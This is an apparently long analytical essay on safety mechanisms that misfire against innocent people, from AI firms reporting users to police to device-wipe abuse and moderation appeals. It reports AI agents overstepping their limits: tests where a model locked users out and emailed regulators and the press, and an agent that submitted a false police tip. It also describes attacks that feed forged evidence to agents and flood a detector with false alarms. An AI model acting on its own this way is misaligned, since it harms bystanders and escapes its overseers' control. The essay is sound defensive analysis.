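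Survivors, victims' families and the province are now suing OpenAI in California. Urquhart's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* covers the claims that followed the first ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If the province can prove that, the fault lay in the leaders' final decision, since the software and the reviewers had both worked.

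OpenAI has asked the U.S. court to dismiss the suits and wants British Columbia's courts to hear them instead. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the case involves local policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company didn't alert the police.

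CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a judge ordered the release of most of the killer's chat logs. The judge called ChatGPT's replies a central issue but didn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The importance given to the replies supports the Brazilian lawyer's point that half a conversation is poor evidence. CP24 also cites a *Mother Jones* article reporting that ChatGPT had advised the killer to present mass shootings as fiction. If that is true, a reviewer can't dismiss every violent story as harmless, though it would be unreasonable to report every thriller writer.

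In hindsight, the case for a warning looks overwhelming because people consider only the one account whose owner went on to kill. To judge the June 2025 decision, a court or regulator would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month and how many of those users harmed anyone. OpenAI could work out both figures at least roughly, but hasn't published them.

In the invented example, suppose the company relaxes its criteria so that reviewers catch all ten attackers but wrongly refer 3% of everyone else. This stops one more attack and refers about 200 more innocent people to the police. Most people would accept that trade-off if each of those people got a polite visit, but it's much less attractive if each gets an armed raid at dawn, where somebody may die as Finch did. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on how the police respond to a report.

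The company has an incentive to report users. Like a host that receives a takedown notice, it can be sued if it does nothing, while a mistaken report mostly harms the user. A large damages award over Tumbler Ridge would give every AI company more reason to report.

### Who was at the keyboard

Account records show which password and device someone used, but may not identify the person typing. A flatmate can borrow an open laptop, a former partner may still know the password, and a thief can buy stolen logins. Any of them could type a plan for an attack and wait for the software to flag it.

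Tricking a company into alerting the police has advantages for an attacker over making an anonymous call. The alert comes from a well-known company whose staff have read the messages and found them credible, so officers have less reason to suspect a hoax. The attacker also never has to speak to a dispatcher.

Nobody has reported that any of the referrals described above involved a borrowed or hijacked account, so the argument rests on analogy. The analogy is close, because a report to the police about the alleged child exploitation material in Athenia Rodney's hijacked Meta accounts would have named her.

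OpenAI says its reviewers consider patterns of behaviour over time, but its post doesn't mention checking whether the owner wrote the messages. Some checks are quick:

- Did the messages come from a device and a place that the owner normally uses?
- Did anyone recently change the password, the recovery address or the login settings?
- Do the alarming messages fit the rest of the account's history in language, subject and detail?
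- Did the user type the alarming passage, or did it come from a web page, a file or an email that the AI fetched?

The last question matters because an agent's record may contain both the user's words and text from strangers. A reviewer who can't tell them apart could report the user for a threat that someone else wrote on a web page.

A relative or flatmate could have written the messages on a familiar device, and the owner could have written them on an unfamiliar one while travelling. Asking the owner is often too risky, because it would warn them if they were planning a real attack. The checks can change how likely it is that the owner wrote the messages, but they will rarely prove it, and the response to a threat against a school can't wait for proof.

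### AI agents that report on their own

In all these cases a person at the company decided to contact the police. An AI agent with access to email could do so on its own. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes test scenarios in which this happened. When the model had access to a command line, instructions to take initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it would often lock them out of systems or email the press and law enforcement. In one example it wrote to US regulators about faked results in a drug trial.

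The disclosure angered developers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes one who promised never to let the model near his computer. Some of the anger was misplaced, because the behaviour appeared in tests with unusual permissions and instructions and was not a feature Anthropic sold. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* makes a better objection, that false positives would endanger real people. Anthropic also warns in its system card that such reports could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

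An attacker could deliberately feed a system false evidence to make it alert the police. An agent that handles a company's mail might receive a forged invoice or a fake confession, and it usually has no way to phone the supposed author to check.

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built WhistleBench, a set of staged workplace scenarios, to find out when models try to report misconduct without the user's approval. An agent gets an ordinary task and finds signs of misconduct in the files. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test counts two kinds of unapproved attempt: sending an email about the matter to an official, a journalist or someone responsible inside the company, and saving incriminating messages to a place where they don't belong.

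Agrawal and colleagues found that the reporting rate differed widely between model families. Instructions to act morally raised it substantially. Harder tasks lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent other things to do. An operator who rewords an agent's instructions can therefore unintentionally change how often it reports people. But WhistleBench measures how readily models report apparent misconduct. It provides little information about whether they can tell forged evidence from real evidence, the ability that matters for framing.

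Slavkovik and colleagues argue that agents should sometimes report wrongdoing, but only through channels that someone has set up for it. They propose three levels: the company's own compliance staff, an independent auditor and a regulator. A report must pass several tests before the system treats it as legitimate whistleblowing. In simplified form:

legitimate = authorised channel ∧ privileged access ∧ claim of wrongdoing ∧ consistent evidence ∧ correct level

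The symbol ∧ means "and", so a report must pass every test. An agent must report to compliance staff first unless the matter is urgent. Investigators then open a case, and the system hides the reporter's identity behind a pseudonym. A disclosure outside these channels counts as a breach of confidentiality, which the operator may penalise.

The proposal is an untested sketch, and two of its criteria look weak against an attacker. A claim is "consistent" if it makes sense and no highly reliable record contradicts it, and a careful forger can satisfy both conditions. An "urgent" report can skip the first level, so forgers will write about emergencies. The formula is also incomplete. It allows an agent to go beyond compliance staff only in urgent cases, but the accompanying text also allows this when compliance staff fail to act.

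Even so, the ladder limits the damage from a forgery. A compliance officer who receives a false report can check the invoice with the supplier, and the harm is a lost afternoon and perhaps an awkward conversation. If the same report goes to the police, they may start a criminal investigation before anyone has checked the invoice.

The proposal covers reports about the organisation that makes or runs the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users as a separate question, closer to a doctor's duty of confidentiality. They cite an example from earlier work in which a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. They argue for very strong privacy at home.

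### The tip to Philadelphia police

An agent can also send a false report without suspecting anyone. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form there as if it might have information about one of the killings.

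This was an accident. Nobody had planted anything, and no report suggests that the tip accused a particular person. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the wrongful submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of misbehaviour the company had found, and says all the cases had minimal effects.

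The spam filter kept a false lead from reaching detectives, but it isn't a dependable defence. A better-written tip might have passed, and a filter strict enough to stop every invented tip would probably discard some real ones from frightened witnesses. It's safer to stop the agent before it submits a tip. During tests, a copy of the website can replace the real one. In ordinary use, the software around the agent can block forms addressed to police, emergency services and courts until a person has read and approved them. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because the model may not follow it.

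### A rule for alerting the police

The following rule is a proposal for operators whose systems may find signs of a violent crime. It assumes that nobody has a legal duty to report sooner. Such duties do exist in some cases. US law requires reports of child abuse images, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life.

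| What the operator has | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A flag from software, or an agent's suspicion | Nobody yet | A person reviews it, and the police hear nothing |
| Alarming messages, but no credible danger | A trained reviewer | The operator may restrict the account, and keeps the records |
| Credible danger, but not imminent | A senior reviewer, with expert advice | The operator checks who was typing before it decides whether to report |
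| Credible and imminent danger | A senior reviewer on call | The operator reports at once, and checks who was typing while the police prepare |

A person should always make the decision, and the operator should record that person's name and reasons. Anyone who overrules a recommendation to report should record their reasons too. If OpenAI's leaders did reject their staff's advice about Tumbler Ridge, such a record would show what they knew and why they disagreed. The reviewer needs the whole conversation, including the AI's replies and any fetched text, because reviewing the same fragment again can add little, as the Google case shows.

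The evidence should include something an attacker would find hard to fake in one sitting. Months of consistent messages from the owner's usual devices are much stronger evidence than one evening of alarming messages from a new device. A detail that the operator can confirm elsewhere, such as a public event on the date the user mentions, makes a plan more credible but doesn't show who wrote it. Ten alarming messages from one login are still one piece of evidence about identity, because they all depend on the same login.

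An operator should report imminent danger without delay, even if it is unsure who wrote the messages. It should tell the police what the user wrote and when, what the AI replied, which facts it has confirmed, and what it knows about the device and the login. It should say plainly that the account's owner may not be the author, and avoid calling the owner "the suspect". It should also give officers a phone number that someone answers at night, and send a correction if later checks show that anything in the report was wrong.

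If the report shows that the login came from a new device in another city, the police can guard the threatened school and phone the account's owner before sending armed officers to the owner's door, a choice that Wichita's officers didn't know they had.

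## Limiting, reversing and testing the response

Police can phone a suspect before raiding a home, and operators of other safety mechanisms usually have milder options too. Operators can't prevent every misfire, but they can limit the harm. A designer can apply the following rules in order, though each has a drawback for people in real danger.

1. Use the weakest response that will contain the danger, such as a warning label or an extra login check. A real abuser then keeps more freedom, and a stalker's victim may receive messages that a ban would have stopped.
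2. Act on the item or session before the account, and on the account before the person. The victim of someone with ten abusive posts may then have to report all ten.
3. Separate detection from punishment. A detector can start a temporary measure, but a strike, a ban or a call to the police needs its own decision and more evidence. Victims wait longer to see a penalty, and the operator pays for more staff.
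4. Delay any step that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file or erasing a phone. A thief gets more time with a stolen phone.
5. Tell the affected person what happened and why. This can warn a real abuser or reveal who reported them.
6. Restore quickly and completely, including any strikes. Hasty reviews will let some abusers back in, and their victims may see the accounts return within hours.
7. Make false triggering costly for whoever does it. Penalties can scare off honest people who have little evidence, so the operator should impose them for lying and not for every rejected report.

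A mild response protects a bystander even if nobody notices the mistake. An explanation helps only if the bystander acts on it, and a penalty works only if the operator identifies the attacker, so the rules on explanations and penalties come later. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a platform penalizes people who lie to it. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), platforms' transparency reports often leave out how they handle misuse of their reporting tools.

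### How one update stopped 8.5 million computers

The first rule also applies to a security program's privileges. CrowdStrike's Falcon watches Windows computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware, the memory and every other program, so Falcon can stop a malicious program there before it does anything. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows closes an ordinary program that crashes and keeps running.

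According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out an update to Falcon's detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules and the rules used in testing accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

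Microsoft estimated that the update hit about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The affected devices included computers at hospitals and airlines. CIO Dive puts the losses at more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. Bringing about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations back online took until 29 July.

There was no attack that day, but an intruder who controlled the update system could have done the same damage, and so could a rule that wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as malware.

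CrowdStrike now releases new detection rules in stages, first to test machines and then to successively larger groups of customers. After each stage, the company waits and checks for crashes, slowdowns or a jump in false positives, and it can withdraw the rules before they go further. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires gradual release by security companies in its partner programme.

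If the faulty rules had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing rules in stages does delay protection. If a company releases them to 1% of customers, then to 10%, then to everyone, with six hours between stages, nine customers in ten wait 12 hours for protection against a new attack. When an attack is already spreading, the company can shorten the waits to minutes, which would still have been long enough to notice that the first computers to receive the faulty rules had stopped working.

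Microsoft also wants to let security programs run outside the kernel, where a crash would do less damage. CIO Dive reports that this could take years and that the programs would lose some of their power. Outside the kernel, a security program can detect another program only after it has started, which may be too late if that program does its damage quickly. The security program also runs more slowly, and malware can shut it down more easily. An executive at the security company ESET expects some functions to move out of the kernel and others to stay. Staged release seems better for now, since it delays new protection by hours and leaves the program's abilities intact.

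Recovery was slow partly because a computer that won't start can't download a repair in the usual way. Microsoft has since added a recovery mode that can download one.

### Why erasing a device needs a second proof

Google's Find Hub lets people find, lock or erase a lost Android device. In September 2025, the South Korean security firm Genians detected attackers linked to North Korea using it to erase victims' phones. The attackers infected victims' computers, stole their Google passwords, logged in to Find Hub and ordered the erasure (The Hacker News, 2025). Google said the attackers hadn't exploited a flaw and recommended that users turn on two-step verification (Android Authority, *Hackers are abusing Find Hub to track and wipe Android devices*, 2025).

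Google was right that Find Hub worked as designed, but the service should require stronger evidence than a password before it erases a phone. Someone who enters the right password may not be the phone's owner. A password may still be enough to show the phone's location or lock its screen, because the owner can recover from a mistake, but nobody can recover photographs that existed only on an erased phone.

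The second proof must also be something the attacker can't access. In one case, the attackers logged in to the victim's recovery email account, deleted Google's security alerts and emptied the trash. They could have opened a confirmation link sent to that address. They also controlled a victim's computer for over a year and used its webcam to see when the owner was away, so they could have approved a request sent to that computer. Genians recommends extra verification for erasure requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android Devices Targeted By KONNI APT in Find Hub Exploitation*.

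For most online services, the second proof is the user's phone, which the honest user of Find Hub has lost. A physical security key or a printed backup code would work instead, but many people have neither, especially just after a robbery.

A delay could help owners whose password someone else has obtained. When someone with only a password asks for an erasure, the service could lock the phone at once and erase it a day later, unless the request is cancelled with the owner's fingerprint or face. An owner who still has the phone would see the warning and could cancel, which a thief could not do. Modern phones encrypt their storage, so the lock would protect most of the data during that day, but it may not be enough for an activist whose phone holds the names of North Korean defectors. Activists at such risk could register a security key in advance so that they can still erase their phones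 immediately.

Android already has most of the parts of a limited, reversible response to theft. According to Android Authority's *Android 17's latest anti-theft feature stops thieves who already have your PIN* (2026), marking a phone as lost now blocks new Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections, and a thief needs more than the PIN to undo it. But Android Authority also points out that anyone who knew a phone's number could potentially lock it with a separate tool, Remote Lock. Google's *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (2026) describes an optional security question for Remote Lock. This weak check is tolerable because the owner can unlock the phone again, though a stranger could still be a nuisance.

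The same weakness is more dangerous in a company, where one administrator may be able to erase every device. On 11 March 2026, attackers struck Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. A source cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026) said they appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing a company's devices, to send an erase command to every device connected to it. An employee said this included personal phones with the company's email on them. According to Healthcare Dive, Stryker's chief executive said the attack erased 40,000 laptops, and the company didn't restore its operations until the first week of April.

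A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for erasing devices. Microsoft explains that Intune administrators can't approve their own requests, however senior they are. An attacker then has to take over two accounts. An honest administrator who wants to erase a stolen laptop at midnight also has to get a colleague's approval, so Microsoft advises companies to plan who can approve requests and how quickly.

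A limit on how many devices can be erased per hour would help even if the attacker had both accounts. Few companies lose 20 laptops in an hour, and at 20 erasures an hour, an attacker would need 83 days to erase 40,000 devices.

### Suspending an account or hiding a post

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 abuse reports a day, each about one post by a different person, and 5% are malicious reports against innocent users. If the platform suspends every reported account and an appeal takes 10 days, the 50 innocent users reported each day lose a total of 50 × 240 = 12,000 hours of account access. If it instead hides each reported post for 24 hours while a reviewer checks it, their posts are hidden for a total of 50 × 24 = 1,200 hours.

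The tenfold difference comes entirely from the waiting time. It would be larger if the calculation treated a suspended account as a bigger loss than a hidden post. Ten days may also be too low an estimate. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU, took 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). At that speed, the 50 suspensions would total 78,000 account-hours.

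The gentler design also allows harm that these figures don't include. The other 950 reports are correct, and those 950 abusers keep their accounts until a reviewer gets to them. Suppose one in ten of them publishes another abusive post in that time, and each post stays visible for six hours. Suspension would have prevented those 95 posts and 570 hours of visible abuse.

To compare the designs, someone has to decide how bad an hour of visible abuse is. Let *w* be the number of hours of wrongful suspension that would be equally bad, and count an hour with a hidden post as equal to an hour without an account. That second assumption favours suspension. Let *m* be the share of reports that are malicious. The two designs do equal harm per report when

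240*m* = 24*m* + 0.6*w*(1 − *m*)

The 0.6 is the one-in-ten chance of another abusive post multiplied by its six hours. If *w* is 10, the designs break even when *m*, the share of reports that are malicious, is 6 ÷ 222, or about 2.7%. Suspension is better below that share, and hiding the post is better above it. At 5%, the total is 6,900 hours for hiding the post and 12,000 for suspension.

The answer depends heavily on *w*. For mild insults, *w* might be 1, and hiding is better once 0.3% of reports are malicious. For threats or a victim's home address, *w* might be 100, which raises the break-even point to about 22%, so suspension is much better when 5% of reports are malicious. A platform should therefore choose a response and track the share of malicious reports separately for each kind of abuse.

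That share can also change quickly. If 20 of a platform's 1,000 daily reports are malicious and *w* is 10, suspension is the better choice. Eight more malicious reports a day would make it the worse one.

A third design does better than both in this example. The platform hides the post and stops the account from posting for 24 hours, but the owner can still read messages and their other posts stay online.

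| | Suspend until appeal | Hide the post | Hide the post and pause posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users' loss | 12,000 hours | 1,200 hours | 2,400 hours |
| Further abusive posts | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Total harm if *w* = 10 | 12,000 hours | 6,900 hours | 2,400 hours |

The pause prevents as much abuse as the suspension because a reviewer decides each case before the pause ends. At three minutes a report, reviewing 1,000 reports a day takes 50 hours of staff time, whereas the platform that suspends accounts needs staff only for appeals. If the reviewers fall ten days behind and the platform keeps extending its pauses, innocent users' loss rises tenfold. The example also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that suspended abusers don't open new accounts.

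### Attacking the mechanism before somebody else does

Most of the numbers in that comparison are guesses, but an operator can measure several of them by trying to make its own mechanism misfire. A test could go like this:

1. Create accounts to play the bystanders, or recruit volunteers, and give some of them histories that come close to breaking the rules. Keep real users out of it.
2. Replace every connection to the outside world with a dummy, so that a successful test can't send a real report to the police or erase a real phone.
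3. Give a budget to testers who didn't build the mechanism, with only the access a stranger would have. Ask them to cause as many misfires as they can.
4. Let each response run its course. Someone without contacts inside the company should then try to undo it through the public appeal process.
5. Run examples of real danger through the same version, to see what it misses.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the mechanism, and whenever new tools make attacks cheaper.

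The operator needs four results. The table's figures are invented. A bystander-hour is an hour in which one innocent person goes without an account, a post or a service.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Misfires ÷ attempts | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Attacker's cost per bystander-hour | Money and paid time ÷ hours lost | $600 ÷ 720 hours = $0.83 |
| Restoration time | From the misfire until everything is back | Half within 20 hours, two never |
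| Harm from missed dangers | Real dangers missed, weighted by severity | 35 of 500, up from 20 |

The cost per bystander-hour is easier to measure than the cost ratio, because nobody has to put a price on the bystander's loss. It also shows how much a milder response raises the attacker's cost per hour. If each of the 30 misfires had led to a 10-day suspension instead of a 24-hour one, the attacker would have paid only about 8 cents an hour.

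The results should include the success rate of the best technique as well as the average, because an attacker will use the best one. Steinberg and Gal's best phrases stopped the simulated robots far more often than the average phrase did. An average restoration time that leaves out the two accounts nobody ever restored will also make the results look better than they should.

Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and this limit applies only to the techniques the testers tried.

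The last row of the table is a necessary check on the others, because an operator could reduce the first measure to zero by switching the mechanism off. In the example, the new version misses 15 more real dangers out of 500. These could be nuisance messages or death threats, so someone should read those 15 cases before the new version is released to judge whether missing them is acceptable.

### Why successful appeals undercount mistakes

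Operators already have an easier source of data on misfires in the number of decisions they reverse on appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website, puts the share at 39% for the second half of 2025, based on the platforms' own reports.

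These percentages describe only the decisions that people appealed. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 people, 400 of them appeal, and reviewers accept three-quarters of those appeals. The platform records 300 mistakes and never learns of the other 700. Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can, have given up on the platform, or are afraid of the person who reported them. With a milder response, an even larger share of mistakes probably goes unrecorded, because few people will appeal over a post that comes back the next day. An operator that switches from suspending accounts to hiding posts may see appeals fall sharply and wrongly conclude that its detector has improved.

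Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show what the number of reversals can still prove. The three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical. They treat reversals as a minimum. If *R* is the number of removals that a platform reversed and *F* is the number that were wrong, then

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*

Here *ε* is the share of reversals that don't reveal a mistake, for instance because the user supplied new evidence or the platform restored the post out of goodwill. The formula holds no matter who appeals. If only a few people do, the minimum it gives is lower but still valid.

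In one example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were correct in the first place. The platform can run this check before all the appeals are in, since later reversals can only add to the count. But it has to match each reversal to the original batch of removals, and it has to make the promise before the results come in.

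Reversals give only a minimum count of a platform's mistaken actions. A platform with few reversals may be accurate, or its appeals page may be hard to find. Similarly, reports that lead a platform to remove something it had left up give a minimum count of the dangers it missed.

To estimate the total, an operator has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the detector, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a rule in the same way, in which case the review will miss the errors. Reviewers from outside the company would help. The staged attacks described above would also help, because the testers know which reports they faked.

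Appeals Centre Europe issued about 10,300 decisions in a year and went against the platform in 88% of them, but in most of those cases the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Among those cases, when a platform had left a reported post up, the centre disagreed 63% of the time, so platforms were missing real violations as well as punishing innocent people. These rates cover only disputes that users thought worth pursuing, so they are weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

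Comparing platforms is harder still. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the data that the eight largest social networks in the EU published for late 2025, the first period under a common format. They found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight, and some platforms gave conflicting information in different places.

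### False alarms meant to discredit the detector

Some attackers may not care which bystander a false alarm hits, because they want the people who run a detector to stop trusting it. Rusert (2025) tested this in *RedHerring Attack* on websites with two automated checks. A classifier sorts each text, for example into hate speech and acceptable posts. A detector then looks for signs that someone altered the text to fool the classifier, and sends suspicious cases to a moderator.

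The attack adds words that set off the detector but leave the classifier's answer correct. The moderator sees a warning about an attack, checks the classifier's answer and finds it correct. After enough of these warnings, the moderator may start to ignore them, or the company may drop the detector. Real attacks on the classifier would then get through.

Rusert tried the attack on three detectors, using collections of news stories and film reviews. The attack cut the detectors' accuracy by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the collection, while the classifiers did slightly better. Short texts were the easiest to exploit because one added word changes them more.

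Three people then judged whether an attack was under way in each of 120 texts, after seeing what the classifier and the detector had decided. The majority agreed with the detector on 87% of the unaltered texts and 67% of the texts from a conventional attack, but on only 41% of the RedHerring texts. This is modest evidence of distrust, because the three often disagreed with each other and the study didn't measure whether they later had the loss of trust in the detector that the attacker wants.

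Calling these alarms false is also odd, because someone had tampered with the texts and the detector picked up the tampering. A moderator who knows about this kind of attack could treat a burst of such alarms as a sign that someone is targeting the detector, and look for the accounts responsible.

Rusert's proposed defence ignores the detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident, because conventional attacks tend to lower its confidence. On the news stories, this raised one detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from about 35% to 83%, but the share of conventional attacks it missed rose from about 3% to 11%. Retraining another detector on RedHerring texts improved it by only 5 to 9 points.

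An operator can also group related alarms, as with abuse reports, so that moderators are not overwhelmed. Mixing in some known attacks lets the operator check whether moderators are still paying attention. If the moderators catch these attacks, the operator has a reason to keep the detector.

### How much to explain

RedHerring needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, which an operator can withhold. The attacker uses these scores to keep changing the text until the detector's score crosses the detection threshold. A website that returned no scores would make this search much harder, though Rusert didn't test by how much.

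The best argument for secrecy is that an explanation naming the exact trigger and threshold shows attackers how to set off the mechanism against someone else. They can report their own spare accounts, read the explanations and refine their reports until one works. Real abusers can use the same explanations to stay just below the threshold, so more dangers are missed. Details can also expose the person who made a report, who may be hiding from a violent former partner.

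But an innocent person can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. It asked the platforms for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules, but received enough information to decide fewer than 150 cases. In some of the others, the platform said it couldn't find the post, or sent only the user's profile text. When the centre received the post behind one Romanian user's suspension, it found that the post wasn't hate speech, and TikTok carried out the centre's decision.

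Secrecy also favours the attacker in one respect, because an attacker can learn by trial and error over a hundred attempts, while a bystander usually has only one case and doesn't know what went wrong. Some attacks, such as TabooRAG, need no feedback at all.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different information. To defend themselves, bystanders need to know which post, file or login caused the response, which rule it supposedly broke, what the operator did and how to appeal. They rarely need the detector's score, the threshold or the reporter's name, which an attacker or a vengeful abuser would want most. EU law already requires platforms to give reasons, and an explanation limited to what bystanders need could meet most of that duty without publishing instructions for misuse.

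If a single report triggered the response, naming the reported post may identify the reporter, as when an abuser sent a threat to only one person. The operator can then delay the explanation until the reporter is safe, or let an independent reviewer see the whole file in confidence. If the response depends on a proof that nobody can fake, such as a signature made with a leaked key, the operator can publish everything about the trigger.

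An operator can measure how much it relies on secrecy by running the attack test twice, once with testers who know only what the public knows and once with testers who know every threshold. If the success rate rises from 5% to 60%, secrecy provides most of the protection. That protection will end when an employee leaves or somebody copies the detector, as happened to Apple's NeuralHash, so the operator should add a check that still works after the thresholds leak.
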